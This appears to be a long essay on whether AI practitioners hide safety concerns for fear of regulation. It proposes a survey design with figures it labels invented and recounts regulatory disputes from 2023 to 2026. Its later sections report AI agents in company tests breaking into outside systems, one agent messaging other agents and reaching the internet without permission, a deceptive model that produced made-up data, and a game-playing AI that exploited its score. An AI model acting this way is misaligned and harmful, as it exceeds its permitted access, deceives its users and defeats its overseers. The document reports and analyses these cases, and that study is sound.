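No published study seems to have asked AI practitioners whether they have withheld a safety concern for fear of regulation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey designed to explain disagreements about risk, asked 111 experts which arguments persuaded them and how well they knew safety research, but not whether they had withheld safety concerns. A good study would need to measure openness with colleagues separately from openness with the public, since Critch and Krueger were concerned about both.

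A survey could begin by asking practitioners anonymously whether they had noticed a problem in the past year that might cause serious harm, and whether they had told their team, their managers or anyone outside. Those who had told nobody would explain why in their own words before seeing any list of reasons, so that the questionnaire did not prompt them to mention regulation. The list would then have separate entries for "People would have thought I wanted regulation" and "It might have helped to pass a harmful law". The survey invitation, like Gates's invitations, should mention neither safety nor regulation.

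Some people will not admit to hiding a danger even anonymously. A list experiment lets them do so without anyone knowing which statement they agreed with. Suppose 2,000 practitioners take part. Half of them see four statements about the past year and report only how many are true:

- I reviewed papers for a conference.
- I changed employer.
- I gave a talk abroad.
- I contributed to open-source software.

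Half of the respondents see four statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth: "I kept quiet about a safety problem because mentioning it might have led to regulation." If the first group averages 1.60 true statements and the second 1.72, the difference of 0.12 implies that the fifth statement is true of about 12% of practitioners. If 40% of practitioners had noticed a serious problem, that 12% would be 30% of those who had a problem to report.

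The estimate is not very precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9²/1,000 + 0.9²/1,000), or about 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 20%. Suppose 5% of the first group admit to the same thing when asked directly. The gap of 7 percentage points would suggest that people were hiding it, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 15 points, so there might be no real gap.

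With 8,000 participants, the interval would narrow to between 3 and 11 points. But at the UCL team's rate of usable answers, that would take about 187,000 invitations, more than the total number of authors it found. Choosing statements that are rarely true of the same person would reduce the number of participants needed, because the counts would vary less. If the standard deviation fell to 0.6, 2,000 participants would give an interval of about 2 to 12 points. At least one statement should also be true of almost nobody, because anyone who answered "five" would reveal that the sensitive statement was true of them.

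The last part of the study would compare private with public answers, as Braghieri did with students. All participants would read about the same deceptive chatbot and say whether the fault was serious enough to report. The researchers would tell some participants that nobody else would see their individual answers, others that colleagues would see them with names attached, and the rest that lawmakers would receive them without names. The researchers would have asked participants for their views on regulation several weeks earlier. The table gives invented results for the share who call the fault serious enough to report.

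| Who will see the answers | Opponents of regulation | Supporters of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the researchers, no names | 60% | 60% |
| Colleagues, with names | 50% | 58% |
| Lawmakers, no names | 45% | 70% |

Here the opponents become more guarded in front of colleagues, which fits a fear of being taken for campaigners. Reputation can't explain why they hold back even more from lawmakers who cannot identify them. They are worried about what the lawmakers will do. If opponents and supporters were equal in number, researchers who looked only at the average would see a fall from 60% to 57.5% and might conclude that the prospect of regulation made almost no difference.

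The researchers running the survey would have to tell participants truthfully who would see their answers, and some opponents of regulation would probably drop out on learning that lawmakers would. The researchers would need to count those who did, since dropping out is also a way of keeping quiet.

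## How public warnings were received, 2023 to 2026

In the invented survey results, opponents of regulation hold back most when lawmakers will read their answers. By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke about AI's risks directly to lawmakers when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he thought government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, he proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences.

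Altman openly wanted regulation, so people argued about why he and others warned of disaster. In autumn 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said some large companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quoted him calling this fear "a weapon for lobbyists".

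LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same complaint about people with no company to protect. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to ban open research and open models. He was objecting to how lobbyists would use their words, not accusing them of wanting to protect anyone's business. The engineer's second worry about reporting the deceptive chatbot is the same.

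Hinton answered Ng that he had left Google to speak freely, which did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. This is a good reply to a charge of insincerity, but it doesn't address LeCun's objection, since a lobbyist can quote an independent scientist as easily as an employee, and probably more persuasively.

LeCun was harsher about company leaders. Futurism quoted his accusation that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He had an interest too, because Meta gave away its Llama models and rules against open models would have hurt it. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* argued that his statements should still reflect his own beliefs, since a researcher of his standing could choose his employer. It also reported his view that calls to regulate AI research imply that researchers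 are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. A colleague who shared this view and heard every warning as a call for regulation could take a report about a chatbot as an insult.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 researchers argued about SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them if the model caused a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

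Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported SB 1047, while LeCun and Ng opposed it. They were divided the same way over extinction risk from AI, so a listener could have guessed each one's position on the bill from his view on extinction. This was a problem for anyone who worried about AI but disliked SB 1047, because the same guess would have been wrong about them.

Doubt about the danger and opposition to SB 1047 could have gone together for at least two reasons. Someone who thinks a danger is remote has little reason to support a bill to prevent it, or dislike of the bill could have made the danger seem remote, an effect called solution aversion. The second explanation doesn't fit LeCun well, because he had been playing down the danger for about a decade before the bill was written.

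Some people did not fit this pattern. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill because she thought it would harm open-source developers and academic research, but she said she was not against governing AI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who expected AI to become very powerful, was one of the bill's most persistent critics. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had been "ambivalent" about the bill and had objected that the threshold for exempting smaller developers was too low.

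Even an explicit request for regulation was a poor guide to which rules a company would support. In his testimony, Altman had called for licensing, which would have been stricter than SB 1047, but OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported the bill, some of them against their employer's position.

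### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark argued that with AI, people turn on the light and find real creatures, while others spend a great deal of money persuading them that the creatures are just tools.

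Clark, a former technology journalist, described himself as a natural sceptic who had reluctantly become an optimist about how far AI would go. For a decade he had watched more computing power produce abilities that nobody had designed in detail. His most recent evidence was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose published test results showed a sharp rise in signs of "situational awareness", by which he meant that the model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He said his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, because a process that nobody can fully explain or predict is frightening either way.

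One of Clark's fears was that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, had described an AI that played a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles to keep hitting the same high-scoring barrel, crashing and setting itself on fire in the process. Clark saw no real difference between that boat and a language model chasing an imperfect measure of helpfulness. His other fear was that AI would begin to design its successors. AI already wrote parts of the software for training future systems, and he could not rule out that a later system would have its own ideas about how people should build it.

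Clark thought people in AI should be more honest about their feelings, and should listen to labour groups, religious leaders and others before settling on a policy. His most concrete request was for the public to make companies disclose more; he did not ask for a licence, a pause or a ban. People anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and people anxious about misaligned systems should force companies to publish details about those systems. He wanted this in place before the crisis he thought would surely come.

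Clark wrote in the essay that public conversations can lead to "far more drastic policy changes" than conversations among elites, and that a crisis gives policymakers cover for bolder measures. In context this was a reason to prepare, but a suspicious opponent could easily read it as a plan to bring such changes about.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", responded to Clark on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Frustration with the company had been building for months, according to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). The same essay by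 another technology company's co-founder might not have provoked a White House official.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Elon Musk, who ran the rival company xAI, endorsed Sacks in a single word. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California.

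Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He told reporters that the company had backed a California law only because the federal government moves slowly. The Decoder also reported that he compared AI disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, and that he wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had hurt nuclear power. Clark was willing to accept a small amount of regulation now to lower the chance of much more after an accident, so a person who dislikes regulation could agree with him.

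By this stage, the argument was no longer about whether AI systems behave strangely. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks answered by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against President Trump.

Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He praised Trump's AI plan, quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval and listed Anthropic's government contracts. He also insisted that the company's models were not politically biased, an issue unrelated to Clark's essay. The episode suggests how far a warning can draw its author's employer into unrelated disputes.

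Clark kept his job, and Anthropic kept working with the government, losing mostly time and goodwill. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that Amodei was in Washington that December, meeting officials and senators to mend relations. A company of that size can send its chief executive to do this, but an engineer who annoyed a powerful official would have to rely on their employer's patience.

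### Testing the charge

Sacks correctly inferred that Anthropic wanted regulation. It was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California law passed in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. It had also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Someone who heard Clark's warning could reasonably have assumed that he wanted new rules, and he had asked for compulsory disclosure.

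Accusing a company of regulatory capture goes further than saying it wants regulation, since a company can want rules without expecting to profit from them. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. Start-ups below the threshold therefore pay nothing to comply, while Anthropic has to pay, which is evidence against the claim that it is trying to crush start-ups.

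The charge is stronger for medium-sized rivals. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.07% of revenue for a company with $7 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate at the time, and 0.8% for one with $600 million. Anthropic also already published much of what the law requires, so it gave up less than a secretive competitor would. But a cost of 0.8% of revenue is unlikely to drive a company out of business.

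Blaming Anthropic for most state regulation is harder to justify. The Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and one company is unlikely to have persuaded nearly the whole chamber. Many state legislators had their own reasons to act.

A listener can reasonably discount a warning about AI from someone who benefits from giving it, but the warning is still weak evidence of danger, not evidence of safety. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems are becoming seriously dangerous. A company that benefits from warning would do so 90% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Its warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 27%. If a speaker with nothing to gain would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and only 10% of the time when it was not, that speaker's warning should raise the estimate to 69%.

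Listeners also don't have to take anyone's word for everything, because outside researchers could test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Clark's interest in the answer would not change what they found. The same scepticism should apply to his accuser, Sacks. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of Sacks, noted that his firm had invested in AI companies, including the coding start-up Replit, though that doesn't make his argument about start-ups wrong.

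### The same argument in August 2026

Ten months later the two sides were still accusing each other of wanting to concentrate power. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which beat leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of one kind of coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quoted a complaint about controls fuelled by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". American companies lose more from delay when a foreign rival is close behind, but such a rival also makes regulatory capture harder, since an American licence would not stop people abroad from using a Chinese model.

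The next dispute started on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, where the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks called the supposed prediction hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. The DMV issues American driving licences and is notorious for its queues. Sacks expected an AI agency to cause similar delays, with models waiting for approval while Chinese developers carried on.

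Amodei answered at length on X. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation as shorthand for regulatory capture, and therefore for concentrated power, while many people elsewhere see it as a limit on companies. He thought both views were too simple and that a rule's effect depended on what it contained. Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller competitors, for instance by requiring more rigorous testing of the most advanced models.

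If Amodei's description of the shorthand is accurate, it explains much of the engineer's first worry. A colleague who uses the shorthand will hear "this chatbot deceives people" as a step towards handing the industry to two or three companies. Saying "I only want a reporting rule" will do little to reassure that colleague, because the shorthand covers both reporting rules and licences.

Kahn, a journalist, sided with Amodei on this point. He repeated Russell's joke that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and noted that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison helps rebut the claim that any regulation leads to monopoly, but it does not address Sacks's worry about delay, because a sandwich shop does not need approval for each new sandwich.

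Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and contributed to opposition to data centres. Amodei denied this. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he blamed "a crisis of trust" that went back decades, and said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their promises. He concluded that honesty about risk does no more damage to public trust than ignoring the risk does (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

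Amodei offered this as his opinion and had an obvious stake in it. Ma also noticed that Amodei had recently toned down his well-known prediction that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, and that Altman had similarly changed his message, as their companies prepared to go public. Investors and customers can make a speaker more cautious even when no legislator is involved.

### Employees and the right to warn

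In 2024, many employees of AI companies could not publish warnings freely, as their leaders could. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned when he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

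In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". The Hill reported that six of the 13 signed anonymously.

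The letter addressed all its requests to companies, so it was not a demand for regulation. But the signers wrote that they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account "so long as there is no effective government oversight", which suggests they would welcome such oversight. The absence of a law was also helping to keep them quiet, because ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover people who report illegal acts, and the dangers the signers had in mind were not illegal.

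In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. California's SB 53 already protects some reports, but only those about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

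Sayidali and colleagues, who favour the federal proposals, write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the breach at Hugging Face and told the government. The engineer with the deceptive chatbot is in a weaker position, because invented checks would rarely threaten 50 people at once. They might count as a substantial and specific danger only if, say, a hospital relied on them.

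These proposals are an unusual kind of regulation because they bind companies without restricting what anyone may build. They would also make it easier to learn about faults without a government inspector. An opponent of licensing could support them, but might also worry that protected reports would be used as evidence for the next bill.

Sayidali and colleagues also cite OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not know either. Some of them could keep their own objections to themselves even if the company's account is true.

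### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 letter from AI employees was very different from the 2024 letter. The signers wanted the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI development if that became necessary. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, posted a copy of the list from the first day. It contains 1,134 people, of whom 267 were anonymous. By September the total had passed 1,300. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Signing it was therefore hardly an act of rebellion at either company.

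It is less clear why almost a quarter of the signers hid their names. They may have feared a manager's reaction or online abuse, or worried about hurting their chances with a future employer. They probably weren't afraid of helping to bring about regulation, because anonymous signatures also counted toward the total.

Andrew Trask compared the number of signers that evening with each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

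| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Google DeepMind's share is probably too high, because some of the 199 worked in other parts of Google. Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's, although both companies had endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, while Altman's name does not appear among the prominent signers, and this may have contributed to the gap. Anthropic also tends to attract people who worry about AI. Most employees at each company did not sign, and the count doesn't show how many of them disagreed, never saw the letter, or preferred to stay out of it.

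The signers wanted different things from government. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for immediate "binding regulatory oversight". Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture" and wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". So some people with misgivings about regulation were willing to sign a public warning, though only one with limited demands.

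Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, had since joined OpenAI and also signed. He did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. His record as a critic of the bill gave him what Loury calls natural cover.

In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that this reflected the unsettled state of American policy. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a blog post that strongly supports the letter, thezvi gave a simpler explanation, that every more explicit sentence about extinction would have meant fewer signatures. The writers also avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown" so that people with different views of the danger could agree on preparing for it.

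Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought they had softened it too much. He objected to the first sentence, which says that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" before adding that this is not guaranteed. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he argued, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising how it improved commutes. Loury's theory predicts this habit of declaring good values before saying anything unwelcome. Here, though, they seem to have done it to recruit colleagues, many of whom wanted the government to act.

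People misread the letter despite its careful wording. According to thezvi, many opponents ignored the difference between preparing to slow AI and slowing it now. He said some spoke of international tyranny, and others attributed the letter to profit or delusion. He is a supporter describing his opponents, so he may be unkind to the more thoughtful ones. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, also felt the need to explain that "they don't want a pause".

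### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's public warning when he left Anthropic in September 2026 was less tied to a specific policy. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" in his posts. He wrote that staff at OpenAI, where he had worked before, had not absorbed what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic, he wrote, understood it but believed that they had to get there first because nobody else would be as responsible. He asked other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions" but did not name a law.

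Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, forfeiting shares that would have vested after six. He mentioned this partly to show that he was not promoting the company, and his resignation post insisted that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". He evidently expected some people to take a warning about extremely powerful AI as an advertisement for it. That suspicion is unrelated to regulation. Forfeiting the shares was a fairly good answer to it, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

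He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead people to skip steps. This makes his case less like that of the engineer, who has found a fault in a particular product and knows how to fix it.

Two people still working at Anthropic then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

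Listeners disagreed about what Coxon wanted. Forlini had complained that he offered no remedy. Two weeks after the resignation, Matthew Petti wrote in the libertarian magazine Reason that "would-be regulators", including industry leaders, were trying to keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He used Coxon and Hubinger to introduce this movement. Petti accepted that many in it were sincere and compared their belief in superintelligence to a religion, but he objected to the policies he expected that belief to produce.

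A listener who guessed that Coxon wanted the government to act would have been right. His resignation posts didn't mention this, but he had already asked the government to prepare for a slowdown by signing the July letter.

By then, one of the industry leaders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was asking for more than preparation. In a blog post the day before Coxon resigned, he wrote that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky. He favoured companies slowing down voluntarily, along with binding rules that might make all of them slow down. Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

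A company that believes stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival can keep developing AI and ask for rules that apply to everyone without contradicting itself, though a critic could call this hypocrisy. But a company that wanted to look responsible without slowing down would behave in the same way.

### Who has become more willing to speak

Between the two employee letters, the number of signers rose from 13 to 1,134 and the anonymous share fell from 46% to 24%. This does not show that fear fell by about half, because the first letter criticised the signers' employers, while two of the largest employers endorsed the second. It has clearly become easier for employees to say publicly that AI may be extremely dangerous when their company's leaders agree.

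That change may not have helped people who fear regulation itself. In 2023 an engineer could assume that one more warning would make little difference to American law. By the summer of 2026 officials were restricting individual models and the White House was discussing how to slow AI down, so a new warning was more likely to affect policy. Opponents of regulation may have given fewer warnings even as the total rose, because other people gave more.

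Most of the well-known people who warned about AI in these years wanted governments to act. Loury's theory would predict this if opponents of regulation were staying silent, but it would also be expected if nobody were, because people who think AI could kill everyone generally want somebody to stop it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare how often equally worried supporters and opponents of regulation speak publicly. Ball and Krisciunas show that some worried sceptics of regulation do speak, but two signers are too few to show how many others chose not to sign.

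When Clark and Coxon gave warnings that proposed little or no policy, some listeners assumed they had one in mind. Most of those listeners were already involved in a fight over AI rules, and they were responding to warnings about catastrophe from a company known for supporting some of those rules. Colleagues in an ordinary product meeting may be slower to suspect a hidden agenda. Of all these speakers, the executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had the concern most like the engineer's, since it was about a particular product. The public argument over her case was about retaliation and discrimination and hardly touched on regulation.

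## What companies and agencies disclosed, and what governments did next

An engineer who hides a fault to prevent regulation expects officials to act if the fault becomes public. People who favour disclosure worry that companies will hide the next fault because of how officials react. The events of 2026 allow a rough check of both predictions, because OpenAI and Anthropic revealed serious failures while the US government was deciding how to control advanced AI.

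### Who revealed the failures

Hugging Face, the victim of the most serious failure, was the first to disclose it, announcing on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI traced the break-in to its own tests. The next day it published an account in which it called the breach an unprecedented cyber incident and acknowledged that it had deliberately left some safeguards off during the test (OpenAI, 2026). By then Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its part for long. Bad press followed immediately, including a headline the day after OpenAI's account that read *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

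Anthropic's disclosure nine days later is a better test of candour, because the company could probably have settled the matter privately. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's account prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. The company found six runs in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic published six days after finding the cases and praised OpenAI for publishing first.

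One company's disclosure led to another's, which is the opposite of a chilling effect. Anthropic also had something to gain from the comparison. It described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about the German website affair, which it kept secret for weeks before acknowledging it in September. On 16 September it published the six further incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the oldest to the previous October. The incident most like the one with the engineer's chatbot involved hidden mistakes and made-up data, and OpenAI published it although no outsider seems to have been about to expose it.

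Ten days later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating far more incidents than the public knew about. It would be unfair to say that all of these were concealed, because some came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave, some were failed attempts, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies.

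A company can also fail to disclose a problem because the people in charge don't understand it yet. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the May discovery was. They resumed testing, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Of the events of 2026, this comes closest to showing that a danger remained because a concern did not spread. OpenAI has published nothing that connects the lapse with fear of regulation, and poor communication in a large company could explain it.

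The table puts the disclosures in order with the government's actions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces that its Mythos model is exceptionally good at hacking |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a voluntary system for testing advanced models |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws two models after a Commerce Department order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models |
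| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports break-ins at three organisations |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside evaluators publish reports on the Hugging Face breach |
| September | OpenAI acknowledges the German website affair |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six more incidents |
| 26 September | Axios reports tens of thousands of episodes under investigation |
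| About 1 October | The Federal Trade Commission says it is investigating both companies |
| 14 October | The commission demands documents from both |
| 26 October | The commission demands testimony from Anthropic executives |

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

American consumer protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against companies that deceive their customers or treat them unfairly. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency began its inquiry in the summer and first acknowledged it about two weeks before issuing the subpoenas in October. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy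 policies.

OpenAI replied that safety was a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC", as Stanciuc reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic warned prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designed its models, and that it would probably keep receiving a disproportionate share of the government's attention. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the same day the company pitched to those investors, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, which it did not name.

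An engineer who fears regulation could take this as proof that disclosure is dangerous. The only two companies known to have received the October subpoenas were the two that had published serious failures, although the FTC said it would contact more organisations later. Anthropic doesn't seem to have received any leniency for its openness either. It had voluntarily disclosed its break-ins within a week, while OpenAI had kept quiet about the German affair for much longer, yet both received subpoenas of about the same length on the same day.

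The details suggest more of a penalty for concealment. An agency that asks for marketing materials as well as incident records can compare what a company told its customers with what the company knew. On the same day as the subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about how safe its chatbot was. A week earlier, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead, had told the industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. The group's immediate complaint was about what Curi reported as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

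A third explanation is that models had broken into other people's computers, which officials would have had reason to investigate however they learned of it. An investigation also comes before any penalty, so the FTC could still be more lenient with the more candid company when it decides whether to sue.

The earlier comparison of whether to speak assumed that silence carries no legal risk of its own. Suppose a company thinks that disclosing a failure has a 60% chance of leading to an investigation, in which it would lose 20 arbitrary units. If it hides the failure and somebody exposes it, the loss rises to 80, because the company has to explain the secrecy too. The expected loss from disclosure is 0.6 × 20 = 12. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss from concealment is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the company should disclose. The two losses are equal when the chance of exposure is 15%.

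For the Hugging Face breach, the chance of exposure was surely far above that. It was lower for Anthropic's three incidents, since two of the victims had noticed nothing. A single deceptive chatbot might have only a 2% chance of becoming a scandal, so the expected loss from hiding it would be 1.6. Reporting an ordinary fault is also unlikely to bring in the FTC. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected loss from disclosure is 0.2, and the company should still report the fault. These numbers are also invented and don't include customers who leave, but based on them, fear of investigators seems a poor reason for a company to hide small faults.

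### The June withdrawal

The government took its most drastic step of the year before any of these disclosures. In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, a model the company let few people use because of its hacking ability. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company called the order a misunderstanding and complained that it did not specify the security concern. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

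There is little evidence that Anthropic's own safety findings brought on the order, though advocates of silence would have a very strong example if they had. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official then blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. If both reports are right, the government discovered the problem without Anthropic's help and objected to how the company responded, and keeping quiet would not have prevented either.

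The department lifted the controls at the end of the month without ever publicly explaining them, as Zafar noted in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). Politics could also have played a part, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk".

There is a better case that an Anthropic announcement about a dangerous model led to the executive order of 2 June, which set up government testing of advanced models for up to a month before release. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to the news in April that Anthropic's Mythos model was extremely good at hacking. However, the announcement concerned what the model could do, not a mistake Anthropic had made. It was also an advertisement of sorts, and customers would have discovered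 the ability themselves if Anthropic had released Mythos without comment.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The executive order stated that it did not authorise any licensing requirement. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote, argues that the government created one anyway. Conner concedes that no single step did this. The argument rests on how the steps fit together:

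- On 12 June the Commerce Department showed that it could remove a model from the market.
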